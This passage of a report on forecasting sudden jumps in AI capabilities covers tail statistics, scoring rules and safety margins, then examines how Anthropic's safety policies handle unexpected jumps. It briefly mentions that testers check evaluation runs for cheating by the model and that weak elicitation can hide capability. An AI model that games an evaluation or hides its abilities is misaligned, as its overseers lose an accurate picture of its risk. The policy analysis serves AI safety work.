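| 99th percentile | 2.3 months | 9.9 months |
| Chance of landing more than five months above trend | 1 in 3.5 million | 5% |

The median moves by about four days, so the forecaster loses almost no accuracy in an ordinary month. The 95th percentile depends mainly on p. It is 3.1 months if p is 5% and 6.3 months if p is 15%.

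The shape of j matters further out. Statisticians often describe the amount by which extreme values exceed a high threshold with the generalized Pareto distribution, in which

chance that the excess is above x = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale is σ, and ξ sets how slowly the tail falls off. As ξ approaches zero, the distribution becomes exponential. Raising ξ from zero to 0.5 while keeping the mean excess at three months hardly changes the level that one release in 100 exceeds, which stays near 9.5 months, but it raises the level that one release in 1,000 exceeds from 17 months to 30. A handful of observed jumps is too few to determine which shape is right, so forecasts of the very largest jumps depend mostly on assumption.

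*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) also separates ordinary progress from breakthroughs. It fits one component to base models and another to reasoning, so its forecast depends on whether another breakthrough of that size will come. Both components level off, so the paper forecast that progress would plateau soon unless another breakthrough came. By November, METR had found horizons doubling faster than before. In the mixture above, by contrast, ordinary progress continues whether or not a jump occurs.

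### Heavy-tailed errors and an uncertain slope

A forecaster can leave out the jump term and give the scatter a heavy tail instead. Under Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom and a scale of one month, about one release in 270 lands more than five months above trend. This adds only one parameter, the degrees of freedom, which the forecaster can estimate from all the releases together. However, that parameter controls both how often large surprises come and how big they are, and because the distribution is symmetric, a five-month shortfall is as likely as a five-month jump. The mixture is better when there is reason to think jumps are a separate kind of event and mostly upward.

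Uncertainty about the slope widens a forecast differently. If the forecaster's estimate of the monthly pace has a standard deviation of v, the standard deviation of the forecast h months ahead is

√(s² + h²v²)

With s = 1 and v = 0.3, this is 1.04 months for a release next month and 3.7 months for one a year away. Slope uncertainty therefore adds almost no allowance for a jump next month, but for a release a year away it puts the 95th percentile about six months above trend, even without a jump term. Forecasting at both horizons requires both a slope-uncertainty term and a jump term.

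The pace can also drift during the forecast period. The economic models in *Forecaster's Dilemma* allow for this by letting each coefficient change by a small random amount every quarter. They average the forecasts over thousands of plausible sets of coefficients instead of using only the best-fitting one.

Averaging over an unknown rate can create a heavy tail by itself. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which outcomes follow an exponential distribution whose rate varies according to a gamma distribution. A forecaster who knows the gamma distribution but not the rate should forecast a generalized Pareto distribution. If the rate has a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of an outcome above ten is one in 150, compared with one in 22,000 if the rate is known to be one.

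Published extrapolations do not always include this uncertainty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extended a steady trend to October 2028 and projected a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval already spans three and a half doublings, and the paper adds that the trend could slow or speed up, or may already have changed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that under exponential growth the median may not be very informative for decisions.

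### Estimating an upper quantile directly

Someone who needs only the 95th or 98th percentile can estimate it without describing the rest of the distribution. Zhang and colleagues did this for benchmark scores at each level of compute. They fitted a curve by minimising a smoothed form of the pinball loss, which for a quantile τ is

loss = τ × (y − q) if the score y is above the curve q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

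With τ = 0.98, the penalty for a score one point above the curve is 49 times the penalty for a score one point below it. The total penalty is lowest when about 2% of scores lie above the curve. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on later models, the share of scores under the curve differed from its target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that did not account for compute.

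There were thousands of open models to work with, but among 20 frontier releases, only 0.4 on average should exceed the 98th percentile, which leaves almost no data to fit. A quantile also doesn't show how far beyond it a jump might go.

Forecasters can instead state quantiles by judgement, but the resulting intervals are often too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked language models for 90% intervals on numerical questions. The best model's intervals contained 79.1% of the outcomes, so outcomes fell outside them about twice as often as they should have.

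### Why common scores barely reward tail accuracy

Suppose one of twenty releases is a jump. Forecaster A gave each release a 1% chance of being a jump, and forecaster B gave each one 10%. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower Brier scores are better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher log scores are better.

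| | Forecaster A (1%) | Forecaster B (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on the jump | 0.980 | 0.810 |
| Brier score on each ordinary release | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Mean Brier score | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Log score on the jump | −4.61 | −2.30 |
| Log score on the 19 ordinary releases | −0.19 | −2.00 |
| Total log score | −4.80 | −4.30 |

The Brier score slightly favours A, while the log score favours B. The two scores measure distance differently. If jumps occur at a rate r and a forecaster always says q, the mean Brier score is

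r(1 − r) + (q − r)²

Only the second term depends on the forecast. The observed rate was 5%, so A missed it by four percentage points and B by five. The log score depends on ratios, and A's forecast was one-fifth of the observed rate, while B's was only double it.

For a developer the ratio usually matters more, because the expected harm from being unprepared is proportional to the chance of a jump. But the log score depends heavily on a single event. If a slightly higher cutoff had classed that release as ordinary, A would have beaten B, −0.20 to −2.11. The forecasters and their judges therefore have to agree on the cutoff before the results come in.

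A common score for forecasts of a whole distribution is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It takes the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be below z?" and adds it up over every possible z. Most of those values lie in the ordinary range, so the tail contributes little. For example, Allen and colleagues compared two ways of correcting 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 European weather stations, one using a thin-tailed distribution and the other using a distribution designed for extremes. The thin-tailed version scored about 1% better on the CRPS, but its forecasts of heavy rain were badly wrong.

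In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) studied proper scores, which forecasters can expect to do best on by reporting their honest beliefs. They proved that a forecast can have a completely wrong tail and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. For example, mixing one part in a million of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one barely changes the expected score, but far enough out, the heavy tail supplies nearly all the probability. Allen and colleagues showed that using several scores at once doesn't help. These results concern the extreme end of the tail. For jumps of a stated size, such as three months, a proper score can distinguish good forecasts from bad ones, given enough jumps.

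### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on the releases where a jump occurred would not solve this. In the example, B would then beat A by a wide margin, but someone who said 100% every time would beat them both.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* tested this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was a signal plus noise, and the signal had half the variance of the noise. One forecaster knew the signal, another knew only the long-run average, and a third, the "extremist", knew the signal but added 2.5 to every forecast.

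| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the signal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Knows only the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall and the best on the extreme cases.

The same thing happened with real forecasts of US inflation. A model whose coefficients and volatility could drift had a lower average CRPS than a fixed model, 0.143 against 0.167 for forecasts one quarter ahead. When the researchers scored only the quarters with the highest inflation, about a tenth of the total, the fixed model had the lower average, 0.214 against 0.236.

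Multiplying a score by a weight that depends on the outcome creates the same incentive. If g is the true density and w the weight, the forecast that scores best on average is proportional to w × g. With a weight of one for jumps and zero for everything else, a forecaster does best by assigning all the probability to jumps and none to the possibility that no jump occurs.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

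Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, put the weight inside the CRPS. If F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome y is at most z, their threshold-weighted score is

∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} equals one if the outcome was at most z and zero otherwise. To emphasise jumps, w(z) can be set to one above three months and zero below. Ordinary releases still count, so a forecaster who always predicts a jump is penalised for each false alarm. In the simulation, with the weight on the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored 0.575, compared with 0.018 for the forecaster who knew the signal. On US inflation, the drifting model again did better, by 0.018 to 0.026.

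This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it doesn't make the score sensitive to a small probability, because the score adds up Brier scores above the cutoff and so still measures probability in percentage points. If A and B use the jump sizes from the mixture forecast, and the one jump in twenty releases was worth five months, their threshold-weighted scores are 0.099 and 0.100, so A still wins narrowly. If the jump was worth eight months, B wins by 0.241 to 0.248.

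Another option is the censored likelihood score, which applies the log score to jumps. It uses the density the forecaster gave to the actual size when a jump occurs, and only the stated probability of no jump otherwise. If A and B agree about jump sizes, the size terms cancel and B leads by the same 0.49 as before. The working paper *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* uses censoring to build a wider family of such scores, and reports that tests based on them have favourable power because of the information the scores keep.

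Weather researchers already use the threshold-weighted score to compare AI models with physics-based ones, as in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026). The paper describes weighting by quantile as less useful because it concentrates on parts of the forecast rather than particular outcomes.

Evidence is mixed on whether weighted scores detect poorly forecast tails sooner than unweighted scores. In some simulations in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022), weighted scores detected tail differences that unweighted scores missed. *Forecaster's Dilemma* found little advantage, and a serious flaw when the threshold lies above every observation. The forecaster who assigns the least probability to values above the threshold then gets the best score, whatever the true probability is. The same problem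 arises when forecasts of AI jumps are scored over a year without any.

### Testing whether the tail is calibrated

Allen and colleagues test a forecast's tail against the record instead of ranking it against other forecasts. Their first check is the occurrence ratio for a high threshold t:

number of outcomes above t ÷ sum of the stated probabilities of exceeding t

A ratio above one means that the forecaster gave large outcomes too little probability. The second check concerns severity. For each outcome y above the threshold, it computes

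u = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

Here u is the share of the forecast's tail that lies between the threshold and the outcome. If the forecast describes sizes correctly, the values of u are spread evenly between zero and one. If they bunch near one, the forecast underestimates how large the outcomes are.

A forecast has to get both the frequency and the severity of large outcomes right. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster who gets the frequency right but expects large outcomes at the wrong times, so that each turns out far more severe than predicted. A forecast can also be calibrated in the ordinary sense but miscalibrated in the tail. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) therefore adds a penalty for tail miscalibration to the quantity that a forecasting model minimises in training.

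In the example, the occurrence ratio is 5 for forecaster A and 0.5 for forecaster B, but neither is surprising enough to reject the forecast. If A's 1% were correct, at least one jump would still occur in 20 releases 18% of the time. If B's 10% were correct, there would be one jump or none 39% of the time. The severity check is also inconclusive. If the jump was worth five months, u is 0.49 under the sizes assumed above, and a single value in the middle of the range gives no information about the shape of the tail. The rain study, by comparison, had roughly 400 observations above its highest threshold.

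### Pushing crowd forecasts toward the extremes

When forecasters hold different evidence, the average of their forecasts stays too close to the base rate. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves this for any weighted average of differing, well-calibrated forecasts. If several people each give an event a 90% chance for different reasons, their average is 90%, but their combined evidence justifies a higher probability.

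The usual correction, called extremizing, multiplies the average log-odds by a constant d greater than one, which moves the forecast away from 50%:

log-odds of new forecast = d × average log-odds

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, studied how far to move an average of experts' forecasts away from the prior. Under their assumptions about how the experts' evidence overlaps, the factor with the best guarantee they could prove approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a forecasting system that averages several runs of a language model, applied this factor to its log-odds and improved its mean Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, with the largest gains on forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives a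 theoretical reason to expect such gains, because under its model a small push is more likely to help than to hurt. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the same factor worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

For jumps, the usual formula can move a forecast in the wrong direction because it pushes away from 50%. Neyman and Roughgarden instead push away from the prior, and Satopää and Ungar from the base rate. In their example, it rains on 20% of days in a region and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence for rain, so the correction should raise the forecast, but pushing away from 50% lowers it. The table applies d = √3 to a jump probability both ways, pushing away from 50% and from a base rate of 5%.

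| Crowd's average | Pushed away from 50% | Pushed away from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 16% |
| 20% | 8.3% | 44% |

A crowd that forecasts a 10% chance of a jump has seen reasons to think one is more likely than usual. Pushing that forecast away from 50% lowers it to about 2.2%, less than half the base rate.

The last column extremizes too much if the forecasters share their evidence, as AI forecasters largely do. Neyman and Roughgarden note that forecasts should not be extremized at all when everyone has the same information. Leaving a crowd's jump probability unchanged is safer than applying a standard factor. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses past questions to estimate how far to extremize and from what starting point, which would be the better method if there were a long record of questions about jumps.

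### How many releases it takes to learn the jump rate

If the true rate of large jumps is either 2% or 10% per release, a forecaster needs 54 releases to have at most a 5% chance of mistaking the low rate for the high one and at least an 80% chance of recognising the high one. The forecaster concludes that the rate is 10% if there are four or more jumps. Limiting both errors to 5% takes 89 releases and a cutoff of five jumps.

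At a dozen releases a year, one company would need four and a half years to reach 54 releases and more than seven to reach 89. Five companies together would reach 54 in about 11 months if their jumps were independent, but a new method such as reasoning spreads quickly between developers. If releases come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the requirement triples to 162 releases. That would take the five companies nearly three years, and the true rate of jumps could change in that time.

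An ordinary release is weak evidence about whether the rate of jumps is 2% or 10%. It multiplies the odds in favour of 2% by 0.98/0.90, or 1.09, while a jump multiplies the odds in favour of 10% by five. It therefore takes about 19 ordinary releases to cancel one jump. Anthropic's record of one jump in 14 releases favours the 10% rate by only 1.7 to 1. Counting Opus 5 as a second jump raises that to 9 to 1, so the decision whether to count it affects the odds more than all the ordinary releases together.

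Learning the sizes of jumps takes even longer. Even if 10% of releases were jumps, 54 releases would contain only five or six, far too few to choose between the two tail shapes that gave 17 and 30 months. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

AI data alone will therefore leave p uncertain by a factor of several for years. Forecasters can add evidence from other technologies, repeated small training runs and the thousands of open models, although each differs from a frontier release in important ways. They can also average over plausible rates. For example, a forecaster who initially considers rates of 2% and 10% equally likely would put the chance of a jump at the next release at 6%. Seeing one jump in 14 releases would raise that to about 7%, and a second jump at the next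 release would raise it to 9%.

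## Choosing a safety margin when jumps are possible

Even when the chance of a jump is uncertain, a developer has to decide how far below a capability threshold to start acting. Acting too late leaves a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and acting too early wastes money and holds back useful products. The best margin depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

### The unequal-cost rule

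Let D be the progress, in months of trend progress, that happens before the developer can next respond. The developer starts acting when a model is m months below the threshold. If D is larger than m, the model ends up D − m months past the threshold without safeguards, and each of those months costs c_L. If D is smaller, the developer acted m − D months sooner than necessary, at a cost of c_E a month. The expected cost is

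c_L × E[max(D − m, 0)] + c_E × E[max(m − D, 0)]

Widening the margin slightly saves money at the rate c_L when D turns out above m, and wastes it at the rate c_E when D turns out below. The developer should therefore keep widening the margin until the two effects balance, which happens when

P(D ≤ m) = c_L / (c_L + c_E)

The best margin is a quantile of the forecast that depends on how much harm a month of lateness does compared with a month of unnecessary caution. It is the median if the two are equally harmful, and the 95th percentile if lateness is 19 times as harmful.

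Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must order copies before knowing how many will sell. In experiments, people tend to order too close to average demand, so a developer who sets a margin by intuition may set it too close to average progress. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) applies the rule to protective measures. If each unit of protection costs 1 and each unit of unprotected damage costs 20, the best level of protection is the 1 − 1/20 quantile, again the 95th percentile.

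*Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) explains that the mean is the best single forecast only when the penalty for an error grows with its square and is the same in both directions. It treats the whole distribution as the forecast and any single number as a decision based on it. A forecaster who publishes only a mean therefore makes part of the developer's decision without knowing how harmful different errors would be to the developer.

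### What the margin has to cover

Developers have usually set margins as a number of months or an amount of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies with the most advanced models, lists factors a margin should take into account, including improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and safeguards that people bypass.

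Growth until the next evaluation is the easiest part of the margin to estimate. If tests are three months apart and the trend holds, the margin shrinks by three months of growth between them. METR (2024) pointed out that outsiders can also improve a model, particularly if they have stolen its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

The margin also has to cover the time it takes to put safeguards in place. There seem to be no published figures for this, although a developer should know how long its own safeguards take.

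Test error can be larger than either of these. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the upper end of its interval was 66 hours, as reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. That is 5.5 times the central estimate, or about ten months of progress with a four-month doubling time. Developers can expect similarly wide intervals for any model that scores near the top of a test.

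### How much better elicitation adds

Unlike random test error, weak elicitation always makes a model look less capable than it is. A model that fails a task may still be able to do it with more time or better tools, and repeating the same test will not show whether it can.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much three simple changes improve results: letting models use far more tokens per attempt, summarising earlier work so that they can continue for longer, and allowing them to submit more than one answer. The table shows average gains for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

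| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget, in points | Gain from repeated answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
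| SWE-Bench Pro (real software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems, each worth about eight points. But the techniques were general and not tuned for particular tests, so a determined user could probably get more out of the models.

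On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and nine when it was not. Attackers often get this kind of feedback automatically, because they can see whether an attempt to break into a computer worked.

Larger token budgets matter a lot in cybersecurity. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. The Decoder reports that no model using fewer than 30 million tokens solved a simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours.

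A constant elicitation gap would do little harm if the developer set the threshold on the same test with the same budget, because the score and the threshold would be too low by the same amount. But the gap seems to be growing. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gain more from large budgets, so a trend measured at a fixed budget can rise more slowly than true ability. A developer who bases the elicitation allowance on last year's model will probably make it too small.

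When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks with up to 32 million tokens per attempt, it saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. The scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) mattered much more. The model's time horizon was two hours and 42 minutes with METR's scaffold and less than an hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. METR could not run both on exactly the same tasks, but a tester who had tried only Codex would have underestimated the time horizon by a factor of at least 2.7, which is almost six months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

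### A worked example

Suppose ordinary progress before the next evaluation has a normal distribution with a mean of three months and a standard deviation of one. There is also a 10% chance of a jump, which would add seven months and shift the distribution's mean to ten. The table compares four ways to choose the margin under this simple mixture forecast when being late is 19 times as bad as being early.

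| Basis for the margin | Margin in months | Chance that progress exceeds it | Average cost, in multiples of c_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the forecast | 3.7 | 32% | 15.2 |
| 95th percentile, ignoring jumps | 4.6 | 14.5% | 12.0 |
| 95th percentile of a single normal curve with the same mean and variance | 7.5 | 10% | 8.8 |
| 95th percentile of the mixture | 10.0 | 5% | 7.1 |

The developer who ignores jumps estimates a 5% chance of being late, but the actual chance is almost 15%. Using a single normal curve accounts for the extra variance, but it gives a margin of 7.5 months, which is longer than ordinary progress ever requires and fully covers fewer than one jump in 100.

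With a four-month doubling time, ten months of progress multiplies the time horizon by 2^(10/4), or about 5.7. If the threshold were a horizon of 40 hours, the developer would have to act when the horizon reached about seven hours. With the 4.6-month margin, it would wait until the horizon reached about 18 hours.

Four months is a realistic doubling time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, and METR's software results implied about four. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded AISI's trend. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November, a ten-month margin would be a factor of 6.9.

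METR used a high quantile in this way for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It generated many plausible growth rates and starting points from its data, allowed for OpenAI having had a similar model about two months before release, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. This gave an upper bound on the time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, five times the model's measured horizon. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for a model to speed up AI research tenfold or to sustain itself without human help.

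That margin was generous for ordinary progress, but METR acknowledged it could not rule out a break in the trend. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, close to the April bound. The comparison is indirect, because the bound concerned OpenAI's models and METR had switched to a larger set of tasks, but it suggests how quickly one developer's models can approach a bound based on another's record.

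The worked example covers only growth and jumps. Suppose that safeguards take another two months to build, test error has a standard deviation of two months, and weak elicitation hides two months of progress on average, with a standard deviation of one. If these are independent and the chance of a jump is still 10%, the developer can add the means and the variances. The 95th percentile of the total is then 14.1 months. Adding the 95th percentiles of the parts would give a higher figure, 18.9 months, because it assumes that every part reaches its 95th percentile at once.

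The parts are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a jump can raise a model's ability beyond the hardest tasks in a test, which also increases test error. The right margin would then be wider than 14.1 months.

### Jumps rarer than the cut-off

If the chance of a jump in the example falls from 10% to 4%, the 95th percentile falls from ten months to 5.3. It would stay at 5.3 even if the jump were worth 50 months. In general, a large jump with probability p affects the margin only if

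p > c_E / (c_L + c_E)

At 19 to 1, the cut-off is 5%. Forecasters will not know the jump rate precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below the cut-off, because the working estimate is 5% to 15% and its statistical uncertainty extends well below 5%.

If costs are linear and 19 to 1, leaving out a 4% jump is correct. The average cost is 5.9 with a margin of 5.3 months and 7.0 with a margin of ten. The weak assumption is that each extra month past the threshold does the same harm. A jump also means that months of trend progress no longer match calendar months. A model that lands seven months past the threshold gets there at once, and how long it stays unprotected depends on how fast the developer can respond.

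One alternative gives more weight to large misses by squaring them. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) sets out both kinds of cost and notes that squared costs lead to an expectile instead of a quantile. An expectile is the margin at which

c_L × E[max(D − m, 0)] = c_E × E[max(m − D, 0)]

The quantile rule balances the chances of being late and early, while this rule balances the average distances. The table compares the two rules at 19 to 1.

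| Chance of a jump | 95th percentile | Expectile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.6 months | 4.1 months |
| 4% | 5.3 months | 6.1 months |
| 6% | 9.0 months | 6.8 months |
| 10% | 10.0 months | 7.8 months |
| 15% | 10.4 months | 8.4 months |

The expectile changes much less between 4% and 6%, so a small error in the jump estimate matters less. It also depends on the size of the jump. If a jump with a 4% chance added 17 months instead of seven, the expectile would rise from 6.1 months to 10.5. Financial firms face a similar choice. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) notes that value at risk, a common measure of possible losses, is often a quantile forecast.

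But squaring also heavily penalises a developer for being several months early. At a 10% jump chance, the expectile margin of 7.8 months is still too short for nearly every jump. That margin makes sense if landing two months past the threshold is much less harmful than landing seven months past it. If the harm comes from crossing the threshold at all, the extra caution does little good, because the developer still crosses almost as often.

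For the most severe dangers, it is probably better to estimate the harm directly. Suppose that any unprotected crossing causes a fixed harm H, however far past the threshold the model lands. With a 4% chance of a jump, widening the margin from 5.3 months to 12 lowers the chance of a crossing from 5% to about 0.1%, but adds about six and a half months of unnecessary caution on average. The wider margin is worth it if H is more than about 130 times the harm of acting one month early. A developer could easily conclude that H is that large for help with a biological weapon but not for a moderately better phishing tool.

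### The case against wide margins

A developer with a ten-month margin acts about seven months too early in nine cases out of ten. Few of these are false alarms, because a model line that stays on trend will need the safeguards seven months later anyway. But acting early still takes staff time, delays releases and leads the developer to refuse requests from legitimate users.

Some alarms are false because high test scores don't always translate into practical danger. In the wet-lab trial described earlier, novices with AI did no better than those without it, although models had already matched expert virologists on a written test. A developer that adds a wide margin to a threshold based on such a test may restrict a model years before it becomes dangerous in practice.

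Delaying a release can also reduce safety. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find software flaws. Holding back a strong model leaves some flaws unfixed, and it protects few people if a competitor releases an equally capable model without safeguards.

Staff and officials who have seen several early alarms lead to nothing may also discount the next one, which could be the one that matters. And if a framework's capability levels are less than ten months apart, a developer with a ten-month margin has to start preparing for the next level as soon as it reaches one. The alarm is then always on, so people can't use it to identify which model needs attention.

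All of these costs belong in c_E, and the best margin is very sensitive to it. In the worked example, tripling c_E lowers the target from the 95th percentile to about the 86th. The margin shrinks from ten months to 4.7 because the 10% chance of a jump is now below the cut-off. People who agree about the forecast can therefore disagree by more than five months about the margin, and they would do better to discuss the cost of a false alarm than the trend.

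### More tests and staged release

Developers can reduce the margin they need by testing more often. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows for more frequent early-warning tests, or a different alert threshold, if rapid progress makes its buffer too small.

In the example, monthly tests would remove two of the three months of ordinary growth. A 10% chance of a jump per quarter is about 3.5% per month, which is below the 5% cut-off, so a developer who kept using the 95th percentile would cut the margin from ten months to 2.2. That would be a serious mistake, because the chance of a jump over the quarter would be the same. To keep the chance of being late at 5% per quarter, the developer needs the 98.3rd percentile each month, which gives a margin of eight months.

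Frequent testing also takes a lot of time and work. A time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR. The thousand or so runs could in theory finish in a day, but testers often have to restart them, and several people check the runs for cheating by the model.

Tests during training can catch a jump before the model is finished. The European Commission's chapter asks for lighter tests at trigger points, which a developer can define by time, training compute or stage of development, and for fuller assessment if the results warrant it. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* objects that bringing out a model's abilities at each milestone can no longer be done quickly or with little computing power. Lighter tests need less of both, but a small token budget hides successes on the hardest tasks. A developer could run light tests often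 and occasionally repeat one with a large token budget to measure the difference in results.

An early test can't replace one on the finished model, so developers need to test again after further training, even if the model's name stays the same. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI received succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

Staged release reduces the cost of being late, c_L. The developer first gives access to a small group of vetted users, then widens it if monitoring finds no serious problems. If this cuts c_L to a third, the rule gives a margin of 4.7 months, the same as when c_E tripled. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview shows that a developer can do this after a jump has happened.

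Staging helps less with dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the weights or misuse inside the company. Those require safeguards during training, so the developer still needs the wider margin. Staging is also of little use once a model's weights are published, because the developer cannot take back downloaded copies.

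## How safety frameworks and laws allow for unexpected jumps

A safety margin protects the public only if a developer commits to keeping one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy for strengthening safeguards as models gain dangerous capabilities. The first versions set how much a model could grow before the developer had to test it again. Later versions mostly leave this to the company's judgement, and US state laws largely require companies to follow their own frameworks.

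### Retesting after a set increase in compute

| Developer | Early rule for retesting | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2023) | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months for improvements after training | A risk report every three to six months, plus extra analyses for much stronger models |
| OpenAI (2023) | Every doubling of effective compute during training | Tests before each major release, and on internal agents that substantially advance the frontier |
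| Google DeepMind (2024) | Every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning | Early-warning tests, which the company can run more often if progress speeds up |

Anthropic's first policy also had a sixfold buffer, meaning that its tests had to give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. How long the buffer lasted depended on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year because computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months. With tests three months apart, nearly seven months of it would remain just before the next test, enough to cover a jump as large as Claude Mythos Preview's. If the pace doubled, the buffer would last about five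 months, and only two would remain just before the next test.

A rule like this guards well against under-extrapolation, because the developer has to test on schedule regardless of what it expects to find. It can also accommodate a moderate jump. It offers less protection after the slope rises, because a fixed multiple of compute then covers less time.

Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It also lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because the short interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were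 improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. The policy still had no numerical buffer eighteen months after the change, when Mythos Preview's capabilities were well above trend.

### Anthropic's current policy

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Each risk report describes the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or automated research.

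Without the 30-day rule for internal models, staff could use a new model for about seven months before a report covered it, if they started just after the previous report's cut-off date. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months would grow nearly fourfold in that period. The 30-day rule is therefore the policy's main protection against a jump inside the company. But the 30 days begin when Anthropic decides that the risk is significantly greater, not when staff start using the model. A team that shrinks a surprising result towards the trend could therefore delay the analysis without breaking any rule.

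The policy has thresholds for four dangers: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None of the thresholds has a numerical margin. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists possible sudden changes in capabilities with scale as a limitation of its case on misalignment.

Crossing a threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Now the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether to proceed. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the argument for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that competitors'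 models already pose.

For models that cross the automated-research threshold, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies when some competitors are close behind and careless, which is probably the most likely situation.

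### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

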